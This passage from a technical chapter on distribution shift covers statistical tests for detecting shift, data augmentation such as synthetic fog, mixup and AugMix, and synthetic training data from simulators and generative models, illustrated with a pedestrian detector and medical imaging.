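
### Measuring a shift from samples

A coverage table is limited to the conditions that someone thought to list, whereas statistical tests compare the inputs themselves. These tests need only a sample from the source domain and an unlabelled sample from the target domain.

A team can test for a shift by training a classifier to tell the two samples apart. The team labels source images 0 and target images 1, trains on half of each sample, and tests on the other half. If the distributions are the same, the classifier can do no better than guessing, which is right about half the time when there are equal numbers of each kind. Suppose it sorts 116 of 200 held-out images correctly. Guessing would do at least that well only about 1.4% of the time, so a shift is likely. The images that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target domain suggest what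 has changed. The change may be trivial, such as a different way of compressing the files.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) requires no training. It starts from a kernel, a function k(a, b) that is 1 when two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ), where σ sets how quickly the similarity falls. Let x and x̃ be independent draws from the source domain, and x′ and x̃′ from the target domain. Then

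MMD² = E[k(x, x̃)] + E[k(x′, x̃′)] − 2 E[k(x, x′)]

It adds the average similarity within each domain and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the distributions are equal, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

In a small example, two source images have brightness 8 and 9, two target images have brightness 2 and 3, and σ is 5.5, the median distance between the four. The similarity within each pair is about 0.83 and the average similarity across pairs is about 0.003, so the estimate of MMD² is about 1.66. To judge whether that is large, the team shuffles the domain labels and calculates it again. The labels can be assigned in six ways, two of which give 1.66, so chance alone would produce this result a third of the time, and a real test needs far more images.

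When only the proportions of the labels have changed, a classifier's confusion matrix makes it possible to estimate the new ones. The matrix records how often the classifier gives each prediction ŷ for each true label y, and developers can fill it in from labelled source data. Under label shift p(x | y) stays the same, so these rates also hold in the target domain:

p_T(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p_S(ŷ = i | y = j) × p_T(y = j)

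The left side is the share of target examples that receive prediction i, which we can count without labels. This gives one linear equation per class, and their solution is the new class proportions, provided the matrix is invertible.

In the earlier flu example, suppose a classifier predicts flu whenever a patient has a fever. It predicts flu for 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. In winter, it predicts flu for 31% of all patients. If π is the unknown share with flu, then 0.31 = 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π), which gives π = 0.21 / 0.70 = 30%, the correct figure. The clinic can then update its summer estimate for a feverish patient from 30% to 77% without any labeled winter cases.

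The method has two weaknesses. Dividing by 0.70 enlarges any sampling error in the 31%, and a poorer classifier would enlarge it much more. With rates of 45% and 35% instead of 80% and 10%, the divisor would be only 0.10. The estimate also goes wrong if something other than the label proportions changed. Suppose 5% of patients still have flu, but another infection raises the share of the other patients with a fever from 10% to 25%. About 28% of all patients then have a fever, and the formula gives an estimate of 25% with flu.

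### How well the tests work

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many such tests on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (everyday objects). The researchers altered the test images in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating and shifting them, and removing examples of one class. They varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected, gave each test between 10 and 10,000 target images, and set the false alarm rate at 5%.

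Most of the tests first reduced each image to a short list of numbers. The best reduction overall was the output of an ordinary classifier trained on the source data, which gives one score per class. The researchers compared each score's distribution in the two domains with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions. Because they ran one test per class, they required a proportionally smaller p-value for each. The table shows the share of shifts that each of three methods detected.

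| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on the classifier's scores | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD after an untrained network compressed the images | 20% | 43% | 61% | too slow to run |
| Classifier trained to tell source from target | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

A developer who already has a classifier can therefore use it to look for shifts with almost no extra work. The classifier trained to separate the domains did worst when there were few images, at least partly because it needs half of them for training.

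Detection rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the kind of shift. The score-based tests detected 54% of large shifts from only 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small ones. When the researchers removed examples of one digit or object, a form of label shift, the tests detected the change in 7% of cases with 100 images and 40% with 1,000. Changes that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to find, which matters for the detector because foggy nights account for only one pedestrian in 20.

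These results come from tiny images and mostly artificial changes, so the percentages would not apply to a car. Successive video frames also resemble one another, which violates the assumption that examples are independent. Rabanser and colleagues left that problem for later work.

### Harmless shifts and hidden ones

A test for shift detects whether the inputs differ, but a developer wants to know whether the errors will increase. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other side. The shift tests correctly detected the change, but the classifier was about as accurate as before. They also found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had assumed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes lean slightly further to the right in the training set,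 but this didn't reduce accuracy either.

Harmless shifts are common because a function may not use the feature that changed, or training may have made it robust to the change. With enough images, a test will also detect differences too small to affect any decision, because a low p-value is strong evidence that a difference exists but doesn't show that it is large.

The opposite case, in which only the labelling rule changes, is more dangerous. In the earlier example of scooter riders, the images have the same distribution in both cities, so no test on unlabelled images can detect the change, however many images it uses.

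A test can also miss a shift in the inputs if it reduces each image to a few numbers. If the detector gives people in fog the same low scores as empty road, its output in fog will look like its output on a quiet evening. A test on those scores may find no shift, or may wrongly suggest that the city has fewer pedestrians at night because the detector failed to detect them.

To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target domain and checking the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this worked with only 0.1% to 1% as many labels as images in the sample. The method picks the least familiar images, so poor accuracy on them is a warning but may overstate the error across the whole domain. It also fails for the scooters, because nothing about those images is unfamiliar. Labelling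 a random sample of target images avoids both problems but takes more labels to find a rare failure.

### Choosing what to label and how to fill each gap

Active learning methods choose which examples to label when labels are expensive. Typically, the current model scores a large pool of unlabelled images, people label those with the least certain scores, and the developers retrain the model and repeat. Labels then go to cases near the boundary between "person" and "no person", where they are likely to change the function most, rather than to more easy images of pedestrians in sunshine. However, this method can miss errors because models often give wrong answers with high confidence. For the previous section's two detectors, labelling every image with a score between 0.1 and 0.5 would find 500 of the 800 missed people if the detector was often uncertain, but only 100 if it was usually confident.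 Developers can reduce this risk by also labelling some images from each underfilled cell and some chosen at random. Leaving out near-identical frames also avoids wasting labels. The random images can also be used to estimate the overall error rate, since images chosen for their difficulty would give a misleading estimate.

Labelling new data is one of several ways to fill a gap. Developers should first rule out a sensor problem and check whether the labelling rules have changed. If the rules have changed, altered or borrowed examples would carry the old labels. The choice then depends on what data developers can get. They can use several responses for one cell. For example, the detector's makers could exclude foggy nights at launch while they simulate some scenes and record others. The table gives a starting point for each kind of gap.

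| Gap | Response | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An important cell has few examples, but the condition is common and safe to record | Collect and label | Film clear nights in the target city | A few streets or evenings may not represent the cell |
| The right answer for the same input has changed | Collect and label again | Apply the new city's rule to scooter riders | Old labels left in the training set contradict the new ones |
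| The missing variation is a simple change that keeps the label correct | Transform existing examples | Darken daytime images or add haze | The altered images lack real effects such as headlight glare |
| The condition is too rare or dangerous to record | Generate examples | Simulate a child running into the road in fog | The function learns features that exist only in the simulator |
| Another organisation has already recorded the condition | Combine sources | Borrow night images from another company | Cameras and labelling rules differ, and the source may give away the label |
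| Unlabelled target data are plentiful and the labelling rule is unchanged | Adapt the model | Use unlabelled video from the city's streets | Adaptation can increase errors if its assumptions are wrong |
| Only the proportions of the labels have changed | Adapt the model's probabilities | Correct the summer flu model for winter | The estimate is wrong if the symptoms have changed too |
| The sensor cannot record what the function needs, or no adequate data will exist before launch | Exclude the condition | Switch the detector off in dense fog | The check that recognises the condition can fail |

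## Transforming existing examples

The developers of the pedestrian detector have 95,000 pedestrians in clear daylight and only 400 in fog. The cheapest way to get more foggy ones is to add haze to some of the daytime images with a program and keep their hand-drawn labels. This kind of data augmentation assumes that, for every altered copy, the change either leaves the label valid or changes it in a way the developers know.

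### When the label survives

Let T be a transformation, such as darkening an image or turning it by a few degrees. T preserves the label if p(y | T(x)) = p(y | x), which means that the altered image calls for the same answer as the original. Training then minimises the average loss over altered copies,

L̂(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ E_T[ℓ(h(T(xᵢ)), yᵢ)]

where E_T is an average over random choices of the transformation and its strength. A function can only make this small by giving the same answer for dark and bright versions of a scene. The developers know that the brightness of a street has no bearing on whether somebody is standing in it, and augmentation is a way to put that knowledge into the data.

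Some transformations change the right answer as well as the input. For example, mirroring a street scene moves a pedestrian to the other side of the image, so the program must also mirror the box that marks the pedestrian.

Houben and colleagues list the basic changes, which include geometric ones such as flipping, cropping, rotating, shifting and zooming, and adjustments to lighting, contrast, tint or sharpness. Random erasing blanks out a patch, which prepares a function for partly hidden objects. These changes are easy to apply in bulk. For a one-tenth-scale model car, Sabouri Dodaran, Taheri Garakani and colleagues (2026) labelled 5,000 video frames by hand and expanded them to 33,000 with zooms, crops, flips, colour shifts and added noise (*Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot*). The larger set still shows only the places and moments in the original 5,000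 frames, so a coverage table should not count the copies as new scenes.

Whether a change preserves the label depends on the task.

| Change | Where the label breaks | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | A "keep left" road sign becomes "keep right", and writing runs backwards | Swap the labels of paired signs and leave the others alone |
| Mirroring | A chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side | Do not mirror |
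| Shifting colours | A red traffic light turns green | Change the brightness but not the hue |
| Rotating | A handwritten 6 becomes a 9 | Limit the angle |
| Erasing | The blank patch covers a distant pedestrian completely | Limit the patch to part of the person |

Mirroring a chest X-ray is less clear-cut than the other cases. A mirrored image of pneumonia still shows pneumonia, but any label that names the left or right lung becomes false. The heart also appears on the right, as it does in patients with a rare condition, and a model trained on many such copies may learn to ignore which side the heart is on.

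The strength of a transformation matters as much as its type. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, tested six pretrained networks on cropped photographs. On average, the networks could recognise the objects until the crop kept less than about 30% of the image. For some classes 8% was enough, while others became harder to recognise at around 50%. The paper also proves that if some transformed copies carry a wrong label, a function that fits all the copies perfectly must differ from the true function. Making more copies with the same transformation does not remove this error.

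### Adding fog with a formula

Fog is a change that physics describes well enough to calculate. The camera receives some light from the object and some daylight that the droplets scatter towards it:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness of a point in the clear image, I is its brightness in fog, and A is the brightness of the fog itself. t is the share of light from that point that reaches the camera, and it falls as the distance, d, or the fog's density, β, increases.

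At β = 0.02 per metre, a pedestrian 50 metres away has t = exp(−1), or about 0.37. Suppose that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the person's coat is 60, the wall just behind is 160, and the fog is 200. In the foggy image, the coat is about 148 and the wall about 185, so the difference between them shrinks from 100 levels to 37.

The program needs the distance to every point in the image, because an even layer of haze would fade a person 5 metres away as much as one 50 metres away. These distances can come from a laser scanner, a pair of cameras or a model that estimates depth. The formula also links the transformation to the description of the operating domain. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which is about 3/β, or 150 metres in this example. For a cell defined as "visibility below 200 metres", the developers would draw β from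 values above 0.015.

The formula also shows where the label stops being useful. At 230 metres only 1% of the contrast remains, so the coat and the wall differ by one level and the camera may record them as the same grey. The image then contains no evidence of a person, and if the copy keeps its label, training will push the detector towards reporting people in blank fog. The developers should exclude such pedestrians from the loss.

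An image made this way also has less noise than a real one. Suppose the camera's electronics add random noise of about 4 levels. Real fog reduces the contrast to 37 levels but leaves the noise unchanged, a ratio of about 9 to 1. The formula, applied to a recorded image, shrinks the noise together with the contrast, so the ratio stays at 25 to 1, as in clear weather. A network could then learn to undo the haze by stretching the contrast, which works much less well in real fog. Adding noise after the synthetic fog corrects part of this.

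Other omissions are harder to repair. The formula leaves out headlight glare, halos around street lamps, water on the lens and patches of denser fog. It also treats A as constant, which is reasonable by day but wrong at night, when the light in the fog comes from lamps and the car's own headlights. The formula therefore suits the foggy-day cell of the coverage table, where the team is 2,620 examples short, much better than the foggy-night cell. Adding haze to a sunny image also doesn't change how the people in it behave. In real fog, people may wear reflective jackets, walk closer to the kerb or stay at home, and other drivers slow down and switch on their lights.

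### Mixing images

*mixup* (2017) introduced a transformation that changes the label as well as the input. It blends two training examples in random proportions:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The proportion λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every proportion from 0 to 1 is equally likely. As α approaches 0, nearly every draw is close to 0 or 1, so the method approaches ordinary training. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Training on these mixed labels discourages abrupt, overconfident changes in the model's predictions between classes.

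The label of a blended example is a convention, since no real animal is 70% cat, and it can change what the model learns. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with two possible inputs, where the label is positive for a quarter of the examples with the first input and three quarters of those with the second. Ordinary training of a logistic model recovers these proportions exactly, while mixup introduces an error, though a tiny one in this example. If the two inputs are equally common, the model trained with mixup predicts about 74.8% for the second input instead of 75%.

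The conflict is more serious for the pedestrian detector, because mixup and the fog formula can give the same image different labels. Blending a pedestrian image with plain grey at λ = 0.37 produces the same picture as the fog formula at t = 0.37. Mixup labels this picture as 0.37 of a person, but a person in fog is still a whole person, and the car should brake. Training images are rarely plain grey, though sky and empty road come close. This is a reason to test mixup on real fog before relying on it, not proof that mixup makes the detector worse.

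AugMix avoids the problem by blending only versions of the same image, so the label stays as it was. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, build each new image in four steps:

1. Make three altered versions of the original, each with one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. Blend the three versions with random weights.
3. Blend the result with the original, again in a random proportion.
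4. Repeat the process to get a second altered image.

The blending keeps a long chain of operations from making the picture unrecognisable. Training then adds a penalty if the network's predictions for the original and the two altered images disagree. The penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average distance of the three predictions from their mean M:

JS = (1/3) [KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) + KL(p₃‖M)]

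KL(p‖M) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when p and M are equal and grows as they become more different. If a detector gives the three images scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the penalty is about 0.14. Three equal scores give no penalty, even if all three are wrong, so training still needs the usual loss on the labelled original.

### Automatic choice of transformations

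With a dozen operations and several strengths for each, developers cannot try every combination. AutoAugment automates the search by having one network propose sets of transformations and rewarding it according to how well a small model trained with them performs. The search takes a lot of computation, and its result stays fixed during training. RandAugment draws operations at random, so developers tune only the number of operations per image and their strength. TrivialAugment applies one random operation at a random strength and needs no tuning. *ActiveAugment* (Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) reports that the three methods performed comparably in its experiments on natural images.

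ActiveAugment applies the idea of active learning to altered copies of training images. It makes one copy of each image per operation. Each copy's score is the model's uncertainty about it multiplied by how far the operation moved the image in the network's internal representation, relative to the average for that operation. The model then trains on the original and the highest-scoring copy. Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi took 1,000 images from each of eight collections, four of them medical, and trained on between 10 and 800. On test images altered with the same kinds of operations, ActiveAugment did slightly but consistently better than older methods on natural images, mostly when labels were few, and had a clearer advantage on medical ones. The differences were smaller on unaltered natural images, and with 100 of these per collection for testing, a gap of a point or two means little.

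None of these methods checks whether a transformed example still fits its label. Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi state that they assume it does, and they warn that flips can invalidate the labels of digits and some medical images. The risk may be greater with ActiveAugment than with random selection, because ActiveAugment gives high scores to copies that look unfamiliar and leave the model uncertain, and mislabelled copies are likely to do both. On natural images, flips rose from under 20% of the selected copies to 30–35% by the end of training. A person therefore has to remove unsuitable operations before automatic selection begins.

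### Gains depend on resemblance

Researchers have measured the benefits mostly on artificial corruptions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known benchmark, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, each at five strengths, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark tests how they handle unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that the error of typical networks rose from 22% on clean images to 64% on ImageNet-C. The benchmark's fog is a random cloud texture, drawn without regard to distance, so a good score does not show that a detector can find a person 50 metres away in real fog.

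On CIFAR-10-C, a smaller benchmark of the same kind, AugMix had an average error of 12.5% across four network designs, compared with 29.0% for ordinary flips and crops, 30.2% for erasing and 23.5% for mixup. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed operations from AugMix that duplicated the test corruptions, such as changes of contrast and brightness.

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed that removing exact duplicates is not enough. Blending an image with slightly shifted copies of itself looks much like motion blur, and networks trained on such blends did better on motion blur although they had not been trained on it. To measure this resemblance, the researchers recorded how each transformation moves images in the internal representation of a trained network. They measured the distance between the average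 effect of a corruption and the nearest effect among 100,000 samples of the augmentation. Across 512 combinations of nine basic operations, a smaller distance generally went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

They then built a second benchmark from ten corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C but equally hard for a network with standard training. Every augmentation method they tested did worse on this benchmark than on ImageNet-C.

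| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Gain over standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points, then 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points, then 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points, then 5.3 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C. The second benchmark shows that most of Patch Gaussian's benefit came from its resemblance to the noise in ImageNet-C, while AugMix, which produces a wider variety of images, kept more than half of its gain. Mintun and colleagues also found that only a small share of the training images needs to resemble a corruption for the network to cope with it. A team that knows which conditions its data lack can therefore add a modest number of altered copies for each one. Fog was an exception, because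 resemblance did not predict AutoAugment's error on it.

Real changes in the data are a harder test. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 networks under 213 conditions, including individual video frames and photographs newly collected by other researchers. Networks that are more accurate on the standard test set are usually more accurate on new images too, so the researchers measured "effective robustness", the amount by which a network's accuracy on the new images exceeds what its standard accuracy predicts. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

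Training on much larger and more varied datasets helped the most, but it did not always work. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network trained on 300 million images had no effective robustness.

These results are weaker evidence against adding fog for a foggy city than they may seem, because ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in subtle ways that nobody has fully described, and no one would expect artificial noise or haze to imitate them. Taori and colleagues also found that augmentation sometimes helps. Combining AugMix with another method gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Mintun and colleagues suggest that these mixed results, too, are explained by how closely the augmented images resemble the test images. If they are right, artificial fog will help to the extent that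 the network represents it and the city's fog similarly, which a team can find out only with some real foggy images.

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach to handling corruption, and finds that features in a network's deeper layers are more sensitive to fog and noise than those in its early layers. Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi tested ActiveAugment on an operation they had left out of training. It was still competitive with the other methods, but its gains were smaller than for operations it had trained on.

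### Classes that lose while the average rises

An augmentation can raise a model's average accuracy while making it worse at recognising some important classes. Balestriero and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50 network on ImageNet with random crops of varying strength and averaged the results over 20 runs. Stronger cropping raised overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. The damage can carry over to a new task. When the researchers reused the network's learned features to classify plant and animal species, accuracy on one species was 30% if the original training had used cropping and 70% if it had not.

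The researchers tried cropping only images from the classes that benefited, but the other classes still lost accuracy. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examined whether methods that mix images also affect classes differently.

Part of the loss came from the test labels. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024), which Balestriero co-wrote, repeated the analysis with corrected labels that allow several right answers for one image. Under the strongest cropping, 83 of the 1,000 classes lost more than 4 points of accuracy by the original labels, but only 37 did by the corrected ones, and none lost more than 11. By the corrected labels, accuracy on the barn spider was highest with the strongest cropping.

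The remaining losses come from augmenting other classes, which is why the obvious remedy failed. A tight crop of a car often shows little except a wheel but keeps the label "car". The network learns to call wheels cars, so accuracy falls on "wheel" even though the pictures in that class are unaltered. Developers need to crop the cars less tightly. When Kirichenko and colleagues adjusted the cropping of the classes that the network was wrongly predicting, accuracy on the affected classes improved by 2.5%. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) presents another method. In tests on five datasets, augmentation widened the range of accuracy across classes less when this method was used.

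A pedestrian detector could have the same problem. If erasing or cropping leaves only a pair of legs labelled "pedestrian", the detector may start to mistake bollards for pedestrians and make the car brake. If cropped images labelled "cyclist" show only the rider's upper body, it may start to confuse pedestrians with cyclists, who move differently.

### Choosing and checking transformations

Developers should choose transformations that address the gaps they have listed, because the gains depend on how closely the transformed examples resemble the conditions of use. The detector's team needs haze, darkness and sensor noise more than rotations, since a car's camera is rarely tilted by 30 degrees. It should use measurements from the target city to set the range of strengths for these effects. It should also add fog to images of empty roads, so that the detector does not learn to associate fog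 with people.

People then need to check the altered images against their labels in every class, especially at the strongest settings. If an inspector checks 300 randomly chosen copies and finds no wrong labels, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the copies are mislabeled, because if 1% were, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This estimate applies to the copies as a whole, so a rare class needs its own sample.

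The team must report the error for each class and condition, with and without the transformation. Suppose that adding fog lowers the detector's miss rate in fog from 20% to 12% but raises it on clear days from 2% to 2.5%. In the city, where 15% of pedestrians are in fog and 60% are in clear daylight, the overall miss rate falls by 0.9 points. On a test set with the old training mix, where only 0.4% are in fog, the overall miss rate rises by about 0.4 points, and a team that looked only at that average would discard a useful change. The team must measure the miss rate in fog on real foggy images, and it should separate training and test scenes before making any copies, so that no altered version of a test image ends up in training.

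## Generating new examples with simulators and generative models

Adding haze to a daytime image changes how the recorded scene looks, but it imitates fog at night poorly and can't add an event the camera never filmed, such as a child running out from between parked cars. The pedestrian detector's team has 20 examples of foggy nights and wants 1,500. Developers can fill such a gap with synthetic data, which they render in a simulator or produce with a generative model, a network trained to make new images that resemble its training images.

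### Simulators and domain randomisation

A driving simulator contains a 3D model of a street. A program places people, cars and lamps in it, sets the weather and the time of day, and calculates what a camera would record. Because the program placed every object, it can also label the image, including with labels that people can't draw by hand, such as the distance from the camera to every point.

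Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *SHIFT*, used the simulator CARLA to make 2.5 million labelled frames from more than 70 hours of driving. nuScenes, a widely used collection of real driving scenes, has about 40,000 frames with 3D labels. SHIFT also covers every combination of conditions equally, so foggy nights are as common as sunny afternoons. A detector trained only on clear daytime frames had a mean average precision (a score from 0 to 100 for finding and correctly placing objects) of 46.9 in clear daylight, 21.0 in fog and 15.4 at night. The trend across weather conditions was similar in a collection of real images, but the drop in real fog could be larger or smaller than in simulated fog.

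A detector that works in a simulator may fail on the road because the rendered images look wrong or because the simulated car moves wrongly. Samak, Samak and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Real Diffusion*, call this the simulation-to-reality gap. One response is to make the simulator more realistic. Domain randomisation takes the opposite approach and varies the simulator's appearance so widely that reality looks like one more variation. If s is the arrangement of a scene and v a random choice of textures, colours, lamps and camera settings, training minimises

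L(h) = E_s E_v[ℓ(h(render(s, v)), y(s))]

The label y depends only on the arrangement, so coat colour and road texture can't help predict it. The function has to rely on features that remain predictive when these vary, such as a person's outline. Data augmentation follows the same reasoning, but a simulator can also vary things that nobody can change in a finished photograph, such as the position of a street lamp.

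Randomisation can vary only what the simulator can render. If the simulator doesn't model the halo around a lamp in fog, no random setting will produce one. Samak and colleagues judge that the method generalises well but is unreliable and needs too many examples. They were comparing it with their own method, but their main objection, that developers can't be certain the random range includes the real conditions, is sound.

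### Diffusion models and world models

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In training, a program mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases. When it is 0.25, the original image has a weight of 0.5 and the noise 0.87. A network receives x_t, t and a description c, and training minimises the squared difference between the true noise and the network's estimate. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step.

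The description given to a diffusion model can be a sentence or a layout of boxes marking where the objects should go, and developers use it as the image's label. A simulator's label is correct because the simulator produces the image and the label from the same scene, but a diffusion model may draw a person in the wrong place or not at all.

Few hospitals have enough images to train a generative model from scratch, so researchers usually adapt an existing one. In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model. They left its 860 million parameters unchanged and trained about 2.4 million new ones on chest X-rays paired with short captions.

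A world model generates how a scene develops over time, often in response to what the car does. Waymo (2026) built one by adapting Genie 3, a general video model from Google DeepMind, to produce both camera images and lidar, the distance measurements from laser scanners. Engineers control it with text, road layouts or driving actions. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded residential street. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) surveys dozens of related systems, including GAIA-2 from the British company Wayve, which generates controllable scenes from several camera views.

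### From a gap to a filtered training set

*Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* describes a pipeline called Dream4Drive, which inserts new objects into recorded driving videos. The detector's team could follow much the same steps for foggy nights:

1. **Define the gap.** The team sets ranges for visibility, lighting, distance and behaviour, so that the new examples don't all show one person under one lamp.
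2. **Choose the scenes.** For Dream4Drive, a language model that accepts video searched 700 recordings for places where an object could move in a straight line without hitting anything. People then checked the seven scenes they needed.
3. **Generate images with labels.** The researchers inserted ten kinds of object into each of the seven scenes, one at a time, and took six frames from each of the 70 videos. This gave 420 labelled samples for under three hours of computing and about five minutes of human work.
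4. **Filter the results.** The team removes impossible scenes and images that don't match their labels.
5. **Add scenes without the target.** As with added haze, the team also needs empty roads in the same synthetic fog.
6. **Train and compare.** The team trains with and without the new images and tests both versions on real foggy nights.

Filtering can remove most label errors. Suppose that 200 of 2,000 generated images have a wrong label, and that a filter removes 80% of these along with 5% of the correct ones. That leaves 40 wrong images among 1,750, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.3%. But if the team keeps only images in which its current detector finds the person, it will discard the examples it needs most, which are the ones the detector misses. With a simulator, the team can instead render each scene a second time without fog and check the label there.

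A filter also checks only what its designers chose to check. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) built a chest X-ray generator called RoentGen-v2 and wrote 623,712 prompts for it. Three existing networks estimated the patient's sex, race and age from each image. The researchers regenerated images whose estimates didn't match the prompt, and discarded 9.4% of the prompts after repeated failures. They did not filter for the disease. In a separate check, a classifier distinguished diseases with an AUC of 0.81 on generated images and 0.88 on real ones, so some of the generated X-rays probably didn't clearly show the disease in their label, or didn't show it at all.

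### What synthetic data have done for driving

Many early reports of gains from synthetic data compared a network trained on synthetic and then real data with one trained only on the real data, which therefore had less training overall. In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave both networks the same number of passes through the data. On nuScenes, the network trained only on real data scored 38.4 mAP, while networks that used earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1.

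The Dream4Drive samples helped, but the benefit shrank as training grew longer. Adding the 420 samples to 28,130 real ones raised mAP from 34.5 to 36.1 with standard training, and from 38.4 to 38.7 with twice as much training. At a higher resolution, the gain was 4.6 points with standard training and 1.4 points with two or three times as much. With the longest training, the pedestrian score rose from 48.8 to 50.1, but the bicycle score fell from 45.4 to 43.9. These tests used ordinary nuScenes scenes, so they don't measure performance on rare hazards.

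Other researchers have generated examples of rare objects and tested whether they improve detection. *SynthDrive* (2025) reports that adding synthetic A-frame signs and warning tripods to a driving dataset raised average precision on those objects by 3.5%. In *M4World* (2026), the developers adapted a world model with a few real clips of a truck hauling trees and generated 500 more. Adding these to 50,000 real clips improved recall, the share of such trucks that the detector found, while performance on the regular test set stayed about the same. *One Image is All You Need* (2026) reports that detectors trained only on its generated images remained competitive with detectors trained on real ones, in tests that included a collection of road-work images. This result is relevant to Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes, although a car must do more than recognise cones to decide where to drive.

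*OpenLongTail* (2026) trains a complete driving model, rather than just a detector, on generated rare events, including work zones, cyclists and uncommon vehicles. It measures collisions in a simulator, where the model's actions affect what happens next. This tests driving better than scoring single images does, but the results apply to real roads only to the extent that the simulator resembles them.

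*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) contains the most useful comparison for a team moving to a new city. The researchers used two detectors, DETR3D and PETR, to compare images generated from a digital twin, or virtual copy, of a target area with real images from that area and from elsewhere.

| Training images | mAP, DETR3D | mAP, PETR |
|---|---|---|
| Real, from the target area | 48.8 | 55.2 |
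| Real, from elsewhere | 40.0 | 50.6 |
| Generated from the twin, plus other generated images | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| Real from elsewhere, plus all the generated images | 51.0 | 55.8 |

One detector did better on average when trained on generated images alone than on real images from elsewhere, and the other did worse. Both did best when trained on the two combined, slightly better even than on real images from the target area. For objects within 15 metres, however, both did worse with generated images alone than with real images from elsewhere (81.7 against 84.3 for DETR3D, and 83.5 against 89.6 for PETR), which matters for safety.

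### What they have done for medicine

Hospitals can't produce more patients with a rare disease on request, and labels require experts. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained diffusion models on three kinds of medical image and used the output to train diagnostic models. If α is the share of real images, training minimises

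α E_real[ℓ(h(x), y)] + (1 − α) E_generated[ℓ(h(x), y)]

The researchers kept each disease as common among the generated images as among the real ones. When they also conditioned the generator on a patient's group or hospital, they gave each group or hospital an equal share of the generated images. If women make up 5% of the real images and half of the generated ones, setting α to 0.25 raises their share of the training examples to about 39%. The generator has no information about women beyond what it learned from its own training images, but the diagnostic model can no longer lower its loss much by doing well only on men.

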